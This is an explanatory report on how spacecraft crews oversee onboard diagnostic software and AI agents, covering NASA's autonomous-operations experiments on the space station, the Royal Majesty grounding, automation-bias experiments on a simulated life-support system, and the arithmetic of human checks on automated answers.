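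In the replay, the orchestrator first asks the crew to confirm that everyone is safe, then asks whether anybody noticed irritation, haze, droplets or a strange noise before leaving. A diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a faulty sensor or data unit, and some other cooling problem. The crew noticed nothing, which makes a leak less likely, but the module stays closed because a leak would be so dangerous. The robot finds no ammonia near the heat exchanger, and other data suggest that the data unit is at fault. The crew then approves restarting that unit, which clears the alarm. The design requires a separate measurement of the cabin air before anyone returns.

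Suppose, again for illustration, that the robot's sensor would miss 5% of real leaks. A clean reading would then cut the chance of a leak from 4% to about 0.2%, or one in 500. That is low enough to justify restarting a data unit but too high for someone to enter without a mask. Houston also had the crew wear masks for the real return.

The replay is easier than the real event because it leaves out the rise in cabin pressure that sent the crew back to the Russian segment. The researchers also knew the alarm was false when they wrote the scenario, and every new piece of evidence in it supports that conclusion. They say they still have to test missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, among other things.

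### Gathering information and changing the ship

In this design, the orchestrator can choose information-gathering actions, which Lopez-Francos and colleagues call epistemic, from a fixed list. These include asking the crew a question, looking up data or sending the robot to take a reading. Operational actions, which change the ship or commit the crew to something with serious consequences, need the crew's approval unless engineers approved them in advance as emergency safety steps. A conventional program then carries them out, following the same steps every time.

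This gives the AI agent freedom where a mistake usually does little harm, since a pointless question wastes only a minute but a wrong command could shut off the cooling. It also lets the agent work quickly when the crew most needs information.

Information-gathering steps and operational actions overlap in practice. Houston restarted the water pump in 2015 to get pressure readings, but the restart also changed the state of the loop. Moving the stuck valve in small steps in 2013 was both a test and a command. The design cautiously treats restarting the data unit as an operational action that needs approval. Some steps that only gather information are also dangerous, such as sending an astronaut into the module to sniff the air, which the authority layer rejects. The safety of an action depends on how much harm it could do and how easily the crew could undo it, whatever its purpose.

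When a crew is present, every consequential action needs their approval. On an empty ship or base, software may act alone, but only if people have approved the action in advance, the crew or ground can reverse it, and it stays within limits that engineers have verified. The researchers' second example is a lunar base where a power connector overheats because it is dusty and not fully plugged in. If a crew were there, the software would suggest options such as isolating that part of the network, rerouting the power or having a robot attempt a repair. On an empty base, it might reroute the power, a change it could reverse, and leave the repair for later.

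Software gets more freedom when the base is empty because no one is there to approve its actions or be poisoned, and requiring those actions to be reversible limits the damage. But whether an action can be reversed depends on how much time has passed. Software can turn a heater back on after an hour, but a pipe may have frozen by then.

### What the prototype showed

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a working version of the ammonia scenario. All the AI models ran on a small desktop computer, so the system needed no link to outside experts. A tabletop robot spoke with the person playing the crew, and a second robot drove itself to a mock-up of the equipment rack and took a photograph. The ammonia reading, the ship's data and the faulty unit were all simulated.

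In the one complete run the researchers report, the software ranked the causes, questioned the crew, refused to let anyone enter, sent the robot, revised the ranking and restarted the mock data unit after a person approved. The record includes every step. The run shows that the parts can work together and that the limits on the agent's powers held in that case.

The run gives little evidence of how well the system would diagnose a fault it had not been set up for. The researchers did not compare crews with and without the system, and they claim no improvement in diagnosis or crew performance. The robot drove on a floor, so the run did not test flight in weightlessness. The researchers suggest trying the system in one of NASA's simulated Mars missions, where they could measure accuracy, workload and trust.

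### Is the crew's approval an independent check?

Under this design the crew can accept, change, refuse or postpone any proposal. But they would be in a shelter without a view of the module, and would learn about it mainly through the orchestrator, which proposes what to investigate next and explains what the results mean. If it leaves out a question, the crew may never think of it. In 2015 the important question was whether the response to the alarm could have raised the pressure, and a clear explanation that the rise was a sign of ammonia would have sounded convincing.

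Suppose, for illustration, that the software settles on the wrong cause in 5 cases out of 100. Astronauts who check its conclusions against separate data might catch four of those errors, while astronauts who see only the evidence that misled the software might catch none. The first crew would then have approved 96 conclusions and the second all 100, so their records would look much the same. Separate data also help only if the crew checks them, which people often fail to do.

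The design partly protects against this. The program that ranks the causes is separate from the one that explains them, so the orchestrator can't simply raise its own confidence. The record keeps the robot's original photographs and the crew's exact words alongside the software's interpretation. An astronaut could look at these before hearing the explanation, though the design does not require it.

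The required air measurement is the strongest safeguard, provided that it shares no sensor, power supply or data unit with the robot. The station's chemical tubes meet that condition, and an astronaut in a respirator can read one without software. The crew would then approve reopening a module based on a reading they had seen for themselves. They would not have such direct evidence when approving the restart of a data unit, but a mistaken restart does less harm.

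Controllers in Houston could also check the alarm independently, even with a long signal delay, because the crew can retreat in seconds and decide later whether to go back. In 2015 that decision took about 11 hours, long enough for a crew 20 light-minutes from Earth to ask a question and receive an answer 16 times. The ship could send controllers the whole record, and they could look for explanations that the software had missed. The crew could not wait as long to switch off equipment that had lost its cooling. During a communications blackout, the crew would have to judge the alarm alone or, if the ship could manage without the module for that long, stay out of it for up to three weeks.

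## The space station experiment that moved mission control's work to the crew

NASA has tried simpler diagnostic tools than these on working equipment in orbit. For seven months, a period that included the false ammonia alarm of January 2015, station crews took over some of mission control's work on a machine that tests the drinking water and on the station's laptop computers. Software helped them plan, monitor and diagnose. In separate tests, software carried out a long sequence of commands after a single action by a controller or an astronaut.

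### Who did what

The water analyser, the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, measures carbon from organic compounds as a guide to the water's quality. Once or twice a week, an astronaut connects it to the water supply with a hose or attaches a small bag of water. Each run takes about three hours. Before the experiment, the crew did little else with it. Controllers in Houston decided when to run it, tracked trends in the water's quality, monitored the machine's condition and found the cause when it failed.

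In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe how NASA gave crews software for doing mission control's work, along with diagrams, graphs and videos that astronauts do not normally have.

| Task | Before | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Running the analyser | Crew | Crew |
| Planning runs and maintenance | Houston | Crew recommended, using software; Houston scheduled |
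| Judging the water and the machine | Houston | Crew, using software; experts on the ground also judged |
| Diagnosing a fault | Houston | Crew, using software, then recommended a next step |
| Monitoring the laptops | Houston | Software raised alerts for the crew |

Houston kept authority over the schedule because the analyser was a critical system. Controllers compared the crew's recommendations with their own, so a wrong recommendation did no harm. The experiment could therefore show whether crews reached the right conclusions, but not how well they would do if nobody else was checking their work.

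The laptops added little evidence. Each of the 23 laptops reported seven measurements, such as memory use and temperature, and the software raised an alert when a measurement passed a fixed limit. It raised dozens of alerts, but the crews seldom used this part of the software, and nobody had a reliable record of which alerts pointed to real problems. All the results below come from the analyser.

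### How the tools worked

The scheduler applied a short list of rules. The analyser needed a hose sample every week, a calibration check every three months and a new waste bag after six runs. The scheduler looked up when the crew had last done each task, recommended whatever would fall due by the end of the week, and then did the same for the next two weeks. It was right in 28 of 31 cases. Two errors occurred because it had not received changes to Houston's plan. The third came from a design flaw in late January 2015, when the scheduler recommended an extra bag sample because it did not account for one that Houston had already planned for the following week.

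The Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) learned what a normal run looks like from records of 46 earlier runs. It used six measurements of the loop that carries water through the machine, the part engineers thought was most likely to malfunction. A run has 22 stages, and IMS had a separate model for each.

The analyser records its measurements every second. IMS treats the six values from one second as a point in space and groups nearby points into clusters. It then judges a new point by its distance from the nearest clusters. The distance between two points *v* and *w* is

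*d*(*v*, *w*) = √[(*v*₁ − *w*₁)² + (*v*₂ − *w*₂)² + … + (*v*₆ − *w*₆)²]

after scaling the measurements to make them comparable.

This can catch unusual readings that a simple limit would miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that flow and pressure each range from 0 to 1, and that in normal runs one is high when the other is low. The clusters are at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A reading of (0.8, 0.8) would not trip a limit on either measurement, because each value is normal by itself. But it is 0.6 away from both clusters, while a reading of (0.8, 0.25) is only 0.05 away from one.

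IMS compared each distance with the distances from training runs of the same stage. It gave a warning only when enough of the new distances were larger than 97.5% of the training distances, so one odd reading did not trigger it. The warning showed the crew which stage looked unusual, but not why.

The Hybrid Diagnosis Engine (HyDE) looked for causes. Engineers wrote a model of the machine's parts, how they affect the readings, and 48 ways they could fail, such as a stuck valve or a clogged pipe. HyDE first assumes that nothing has failed and predicts whether each reading should be normal, high or low. If the real readings differ, it searches for a fault that would explain them.

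If two pressure sensors give abnormal readings, an empty bag or a closed hose valve would explain both, but a single broken sensor would not. HyDE then checks the position of another valve, which shows whether the machine was drawing water from the bag or the hose, and rules out the fault in the one that was not in use.

### The underfilled bag

The first time a crew used the software on a bag sample, the bag held too little water and the analyser stopped. The astronaut used the software to find the cause, then called Houston and gave the correct next step. When this had happened before, the crew and Houston needed several rounds of questions. On a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth, each round would take at least 40 minutes.

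"I looked at the bag, and sure enough the bag was empty," a crew member said afterwards. The case was about as favourable to the software as possible. An underfilled bag was one of the analyser's two most common failures, so engineers had put it in the model. The astronaut could also confirm the diagnosis by looking, without relying on the software's data, which nobody could do with the stuck valve of 2013.

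### What the scores hide

Most of the scores in the experiment are around 90% or higher, but the analyser usually worked, so anyone who always said "normal" would have scored well too. The last column of the table below shows what they would have scored.

| | Overall score | Abnormal or faulty runs judged correctly | Score for always saying "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 14 of 15 (93%) | 3 of 4 | 11 of 15 (73%) |
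| IMS warnings | 52 of 59 (88%) | 5 of 7 | 52 of 59 (88%) |
| HyDE, detecting a fault | 59 of 59 (100%) | 4 of 4 | 55 of 59 (93%) |
| HyDE, naming the fault | 57 of 59 (97%) | 2 of 4 | 55 of 59 (93%) |

The crews made one mistake, which was calling an abnormal run normal. They recognized the other three abnormal runs, but four runs are too few to estimate reliably how often crews would notice a problem. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 19% to 99%.

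IMS was no more accurate overall than a program that never gave a warning. It warned about ten runs, but experts agreed that only five of them were abnormal, and it missed two other abnormal runs. Its five false alarms and two misses add up to seven errors, the same number that a program with no warnings would have made by missing all seven abnormal runs.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any monitor when faults are rare. If *p* is the share of runs that are abnormal, *s* is the share of abnormal runs that the monitor catches, and *c* is the share of normal runs that it correctly passes, then

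accuracy = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

IMS flagged 71% of abnormal runs (*s*) and correctly left 90% of normal runs unflagged (*c*). If only one run in 100 were abnormal, its accuracy would rise slightly, to 90%, because a larger share of the runs would be normal, but only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

IMS was still more useful than a program that gave no warnings. It caught five real problems and gave five false warnings, and an astronaut could respond to a warning by looking at a graph. But the graphs left out two of the measurements IMS used, because specialists had advised against displaying them. For five of the ten warnings, none of the graphs showed anything outside the usual range. Experts confirmed two of those five, but an astronaut would have had little basis for telling which two. Frank and colleagues concluded that crews should be able to see all the data such a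 program uses.

HyDE's perfect detection score covers only the four runs with a definite fault, while the IMS score covers all seven runs that experts considered abnormal. HyDE detected nothing wrong in the other three.

The two programs worked well together. IMS missed the two runs that the analyser cut short, probably because the data stopped too, but HyDE flagged both. Between them, the programs flagged all seven abnormal runs, but also flagged five normal ones. This combined result is better evidence for the software than any of the percentages, though Houston's controllers could see a copy of its output, which may have influenced the experts' verdicts.

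The paper's summary gives an 88% success rate for the "combined performance of the software and crew", but this appears to be the score for IMS alone, 52 out of 59. The crews judged only 15 runs, so a score for all 59 could not be a combined one, and the paper's conclusion gives 88% as the accuracy of the software.

### Faults that nobody had listed

HyDE's two wrong diagnoses had different causes. In one run, the analyser had a bad container of buffer, a chemical solution it uses. The engineers had listed a faulty buffer dispenser but had not thought of a bad container. HyDE diagnosed an empty bag, although that run used the hose instead of a bag.

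The crew correctly reported that the analyser was not working normally but, like the software, recommended checking for water leaks. The score of 14 out of 15 does not count this as a mistake, because it covers only whether the crew called a run normal or abnormal. The crew's agreement with the software did not show that the diagnosis was right.

In the other run, the analyser overheated and HyDE wrongly diagnosed a fault in the analyser's chiller. The real cause was a failure elsewhere on the station that had made the cabin hot. HyDE had no cabin temperature data, and its list of possible causes did not include a hot cabin. A note beside one of the software's graphs did mention this possibility, and an astronaut might have noticed that the cabin was warm. Before the experiment, HyDE had made a similar mistake when something shut off the analyser's nitrogen supply.

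If a fault model does not include the real cause, the diagnostic software may still match the readings to a listed fault and report that fault just as it would a correct diagnosis. Engineers can add the missing fault afterwards, but that helps only if the fault happens again. On a new ship bound for Mars, many faults would be new.

The hot cabin would be easier to fix than the bad buffer container. Software that covered a whole ship would have the cabin temperature data, though engineers would also have to model how each machine affects the others. More sensors would not help with the container if nobody had thought of that failure.

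IMS, which needs no list of faults, gave a warning on both runs that HyDE misdiagnosed, but it could not identify the cause either. Allowing HyDE to report "unknown fault" might have been more useful in both cases, because the crew would then have known to look beyond the listed causes.

### A small part of the station

Frank and colleagues compared the crew's task with running the whole station.

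| | Experiment | Whole station (estimate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data items | 183 | 170,000 | 0.1% |
| Procedures | 19 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Steps in a plan | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| Planning constraints | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Faults | 277 | 13,000 | 2% |

Even these shares are generous, because 161 of the 183 data items came from the laptops. The crews spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems, or about five hours in seven months. None of the faults was as urgent or as far-reaching as the 2013 cooling failure.

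The experiment also did not measure how much the tools helped, because no crew did the same work without them. Frank reports that similar tools reduced the workload of crews and controllers in missions simulated on Earth in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat.

Testing on real equipment revealed problems that a simulation might have missed. The software sometimes took six times longer to process data in orbit than on the ground. This triggered time limits meant to stop stuck programs, and exposed a bug. The analyser also changed shortly before the experiment, so engineers had to retrain IMS and change the code that read the analyser's records, though the tools themselves needed little reprogramming. Retraining IMS on newer data during the seven months might have reduced the false warnings, but the engineers did not do so, partly because updating the software in orbit was difficult.

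A Mars ship's equipment would change too, as parts wore out and the crew replaced them. Someone would have to decide when to retrain a monitor, and make sure it did not learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

### Starting a rack with one action

With the water analyser, software only gave people advice to act on. In NASA's AMO EXPRESS tests, software also carried out the actions. (AMO stands for Autonomous Mission Operations, the project behind both experiments.) An EXPRESS rack is a cabinet that supplies experiments with power, cooling and data, and turning one on can take 40 minutes. *AMO EXPRESS*, by Stetson, Haddock and colleagues, reports that turning a rack on and off takes 47 steps, 57 commands and 276 checks of the rack's data, and that three controllers coordinate the work.

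Programs running on the station's own computers started the cooling water, turned on the power, enabled the smoke detector, started the rack's computer and checked its settings, in that order. The software checked the equipment before each command and checked afterwards that the command had worked. The operator had 23 status items to follow instead of 276 checks.

In the first test, on 4 November 2014, the software shut the rack down and restarted it twice. A controller on the ground started each stage separately the first time and gave a single command the second time. The memory unit had already failed, so the rack's settings did not load. The software detected this and sent the settings itself, because engineers had prepared for that failure.

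Other problems needed a person. The rack's laptop did not turn on in either restart. During the staged restart, a check on the cooling water failed and the sequence stopped. The controller decided the values were acceptable and pressed a button to continue. An astronaut could press the same button, but might not know whether it was safe to ignore the failed check. The controllers also found the display hard to follow. Long gaps between status messages left them "wondering" which step the software had reached.

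The crew took over the start command in June 2016. NASA reported that on 2 June, the crew and the onboard software shut down and restarted the rack without commands from the ground, while controllers watched the data. It was the first time a crew had done this without ground support. According to NASA, the last of three such sessions took place on 16 June.

Most of the automation in these tests was at the last of the four stages described earlier, carrying out an action. People had chosen the action and written its steps in advance. This suits routine work and emergencies that engineers have foreseen, such as an astronaut falling ill and needing a medical rack turned on, but it does not help a crew decide what to do about an unfamiliar fault. Approval was slow even for this kind of automation, and the project took 22 months to get from its first review to orbit, including a series of safety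 and software panels.

A later version added planned faults. *AMO-EXPRESS-2.5* (Allen, Elkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated rack running on the station's real computers. An astronaut chooses when to start the sequence that day and responds if it goes wrong. In some scenarios the software can correct a flow problem in the cooling water, and in others it cannot.

This avoids a weakness of the water experiment, which had to wait for real faults and got only a few. NASA's *Space Station Science Highlights* (2022) reports that crew members held one session in the week of 19 September 2022 and another on 4 October, with a third planned for 7 October. It gives no results for how they handled the faults.

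### Letting the crew plan its own day

Astronauts on the station follow a timetable that planners on the ground prepare to the nearest five minutes. Any change in the six days before the work needs approval from the control centres involved. One astronaut tried doing the planning instead in five sessions between December 2016 and July 2017, which Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues describe in *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*.

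The astronaut used a tablet program called Playbook to drag activities onto a timeline. If an activity broke a scheduling rule, such as by needing a radio link during a gap in coverage, the program outlined it in red. In the last two sessions, the astronaut planned a whole day.

In the fourth session, the astronaut made a plan that still broke a rule. Playbook marked the times when an activity could not be scheduled, but it checked only one move at a time. One activity appeared to have no allowed time because the astronaut would have had to move several others first to make room for it. The astronaut could see that the plan was wrong but not how to fix it. The plan from the fifth session broke no rules.

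Ground teams found the test harder to accommodate. Controllers still had to review the plan, so the astronaut had to finish it two days ahead. Some specialists did not know until the day before when the crew would need them, and teams had to rearrange their shifts. On a Mars mission, controllers could still review a plan made two days ahead, because a message and its reply would take only 40 minutes. When a repair runs late or a machine fails, the crew would gain more from changing the plan on the same day, which this test did not allow. AMO-EXPRESS 2.5 allowed same-day changes, but only for one simulated task.

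Researchers have continued this work in analog missions, where volunteers live in isolation on Earth and do a crew's work. Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025), in *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, tested 16 volunteers, half of whom had extra scheduling aids. Those with the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer rules, but with so few people neither difference was statistically significant.

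In the same missions, volunteers could also move some activities whenever they liked, and they moved about one in four. Marquez (2025) reports in *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* that about half of these changes were by 30 minutes or less, and a sixth were by five minutes or less. Volunteers often moved an activity to the time they were actually doing it. An up-to-date timetable would also help a crew's software, because a scheduler like the one for the water analyser makes mistakes when its plan is out of date.

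## Crews that stop checking: simulated life support and the grounding of the Royal Majesty

In the water-analyser experiment, Houston could catch the crew's mistakes. On the way to Mars, the crew would often be the only check on the ship's software. The software would nearly always be right, and people are bad at checking systems like that. In 1995 the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a false position for more than a day. In experiments on a simulated spacecraft, trained volunteers accepted wrong diagnoses even after opening the readings that contradicted them.

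### The voyage of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure.

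Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed but doesn't account for drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed two short codes, "SOL" and "DR", on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

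The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark, so it treated an estimated position as a satellite one. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the data would check whether it was valid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank positions.

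The wind slowly pushed the ship to the west. At 22:25 on 10 June, it ran onto a sandbank near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles (about 31 km) from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, but that is the time since departure. The ship had been without a satellite position for about 33 and a half hours.

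### Checks that shared one error

The officers did check the ship's position, but several of their checks could not have shown that it was wrong.

| Check | Source of information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly plot on the paper chart | GPS receiver | Agreed with the planned route |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver | Showed the ship within 200 metres of its route |
| Position alarm | GPS receiver and the autopilot's own estimate | Never sounded |
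| Loran-C, a second navigation receiver | Radio stations on land | Worked, but nobody compared it properly with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Stayed at zero, the harbour setting, so it could not sound |
| Buoys, lights and shallow water | Officers and lookouts | Officers mistook one buoy, missed another and ignored warnings |

The officers copied the coordinates for their hourly plots from the GPS receiver, so the plots were not the independent check they appeared to be. The same screen showed "SOL" and "DR". The officers knew what these codes meant, but none remembered seeing them before the accident.

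The position alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoning position and sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions always agreed. Earlier GPS problems had usually made the radar map jump and set off this alarm. The officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of looking at the receiver, so its silence probably reassured them.

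Other sources could have revealed the error. The Loran-C receiver gave the correct position where the ship ran aground. The chief officer said he had compared it with the GPS twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning if it had been at its usual setting of 3 metres.

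The third source was the view from the bridge. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes. The echo probably came from another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but the GPS position supported his guess and he accepted it. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead, he acknowledged each report but took no action.

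The captain kept checking that evening. He telephoned or visited the bridge several times, asked about both buoys, and looked at the chart and the radar map. But the chart and the map both used the GPS position, and his officers' answers about the buoys depended on it indirectly. These sources all shared the same error, and he took their agreement as confirmation.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the officers' overreliance on automation and the company's failure to train them properly among the probable causes. The full report also cites the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. The officers had years of experience at sea, but none had previously worked on a ship with this kind of automated bridge. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and then taken a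 two-hour nap.

The GPS had worked well for about three and a half years, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have stopped seeing a need to check it against a second source. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". The manual proposed automating the supervision as well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), twelve years before the accident. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to notice when the automation goes wrong and take over, but the automation has removed the everyday work that would have prepared them to do either.

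Taking over from a computer requires physical skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the plant behaves, which is hard to recall if seldom used. It also requires a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual.

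Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers may require operators to write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers without noticing what they are. The Royal Majesty's hourly plots are a good example.

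Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a Mars ship's cabin has a slow leak and the software keeps adding gas to hold the pressure steady. An astronaut watching the pressure would see a normal reading and might learn of the leak only when the gas supply runs low. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own actions for unusual changes, such as a valve opening more often than before.

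Bainbridge's most difficult objection concerns decisions that the computer makes better than the operator. If a computer uses more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But designers chose the computer because they thought human judgement was inadequate for the task, so it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

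This conclusion is too strong for some tasks. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the empty water bag on the space station, which an astronaut confirmed by looking. The conclusion applies better to a diagnosis that depends on dozens of readings and a detailed model of the equipment. Experiments are needed to find out how well people check a diagnosis when they do have the information they need.

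### A simulated life-support system

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life support system, which automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until a valve, sensor or mixer fails. The operator must then find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that tests the radio link.

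Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students in Berlin on this simulation. One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups had software that identified the fault, with each successive group's software covering later stages of the job.

Everyone had 4.5 hours of training and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told the students who had an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Students had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

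The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last, and three of the groups had an aid in the middle three. With the aid, these groups identified almost 100% of the faults correctly on the first attempt, compared with an average of 91% for the group without one. The students whose aid also carried out the response took 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, while those in the other two aided groups took more than 28 seconds.

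### When the aid was wrong

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one.

| What the aid did | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | 1 of 14 |
| Named the cause | 6 of 14 |
| Named the cause and listed what to do | 7 of 14 |
| Named the cause and carried out the response once the student agreed | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Nearly everyone without an aid identified the fault, so it was not especially hard. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, and leaving the repair to a person did not make that person better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

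Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to what they saw.

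To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it, and five of those had opened every necessary reading. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradictory readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

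Five people are too few to say how common this is, but the result matters for a spacecraft because records of a crew's checks could look excellent even if the checks achieved little. For example, a rule that an astronaut must open three graphs before approving a repair can ensure that the graphs appear on the screen, but not that the astronaut compares them with the diagnosis.

Some checks also take more effort than opening a graph. For the most complicated faults, students had to change something in the system and watch the result. The group with the most automated aid often skipped this step. Controllers in Houston used this kind of test on the stuck cooling valve in 2013.

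Even so, the aid helped in this experiment. Even counting the wrong diagnosis, students with an aid diagnosed about 98% of faults correctly, well above the group without one. Whether that makes up for the errors depends on how much harm each error does. A program that prevents many small mistakes could still do more harm than good if it leads the crew into one that cannot be undone.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a similar pattern in an air traffic control task. People who used an aid to predict conflicts between aircraft were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which professional pilots in simulated icing conditions also did worse with a wrong recommendation than with none, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving.

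### When the aid was withdrawn

In the last block of the first experiment, all the students had to work by hand again, without the aid. They were no worse at diagnosis than in the first block, and they had become faster, so using an aid for two hours had not damaged their understanding of the system.

Students who had carried out the responses themselves became better at manually keeping oxygen within its limits, while those whose aid had done it for them became slightly worse. The effect was small, but it fits Bainbridge's argument, because the aided students failed to improve only at the skill they had not been practising.

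The students had only two hours in which to lose their skill, and Manzey and colleagues warn that their results may understate the loss in real work, where it can develop over months or years. Astronauts would start with far more skill than the students, who had only a few hours of practice, but would also have much longer to lose it.

### A night without sleep

In another experiment, the Berlin laboratory tested 32 students on AutoCAMS once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, and half had one that also carried out the response. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. That session was in the daytime for half of the students and at night for the others.

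Of the 16 students who faced the wrong diagnosis during the day, 7 accepted it, compared with only 1 of 16 at night. The tired students opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer to check each diagnosis. They seem to have known that they were likely to make mistakes and worked more carefully.

This care made the work feel like more of an effort at night and slowed the students' responses to the radio-link icon. With the more capable aid, students identified faults as fast at night as in the daytime, but they were much slower at night when they had to work by hand again. An exhausted crew might therefore check its software well but struggle to take over its work by hand.

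One sleepless night is also different from months of slightly poor sleep. The students knew they were tired and had to keep going for only a few hours. People who lose a little sleep every night may not notice how much it affects them, and they can't make an extra effort every day for nine months.

### More automation, and a harder fall

Two of the Berlin researchers and American colleagues later pooled results from 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improved with more automation, −1 if it always got worse, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

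| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| How demanding people found the work | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is happening and what comes next) | −0.29 |

The researchers compared this to felling trees, since a taller tree has farther to fall. The trade-off looked strongest when software went beyond analysing a problem to choosing or carrying out the response. In experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

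That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only two experiments, both described above and both using AutoCAMS. One compared just two aids, so its correlation could only be −1, 0 or +1. The wider pattern has more support, but only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the volunteers were students.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected that the trade-off might not appear in real work. They did not find it when trained operators used a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. The team that did the pooled analysis replied that this was not a proper test, because their claim was about what happens when the automation itself fails.

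The objection matters for spaceflight because astronauts are more like plant operators than students. They have long training, written procedures and colleagues who can help. But the Royal Majesty's officers had those things too, and the most important skill on a Mars ship might be one the crew has not used for months. It is reasonable to expect some loss of performance when software fails, but not to use any of these correlations to estimate its size.

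### The arithmetic of a shared duty

Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and a crew checks every answer but misses 10% of the errors. Then only 0.5% of all answers (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) are errors that get past the crew, which makes human oversight look very effective.

Now suppose that the crew accepts 80% of the answers unchecked. All the errors among those get through, as do 10% of the errors among the rest. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *u* is the share that the crew accepts unchecked, and *m* is the share of errors that the crew misses when it does check, then

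share of answers that are uncaught errors = *e* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*] = 0.05 × [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1] = 4.1%

Among 1,000 answers, 41 errors would get through instead of 5. The crew would still have the same authority to overrule the software and would be just as good at checking whenever they tried.

| Share accepted unchecked | Uncaught errors if 5% of answers are wrong | Uncaught errors if 1% of answers are wrong |
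|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 0.55% |
| 80% | 4.1% | 0.82% |
| All | 5% | 1% |

Better software does not always make a crew and its software safer together. A crew that checks every answer from the worse system lets through 0.5% wrong answers. If engineers replace it with the better system and the crew stops checking, 1% get through, which is twice as many. The crew would save a great deal of time, which could justify the extra errors in minor decisions but not in decisions about the cabin's air.

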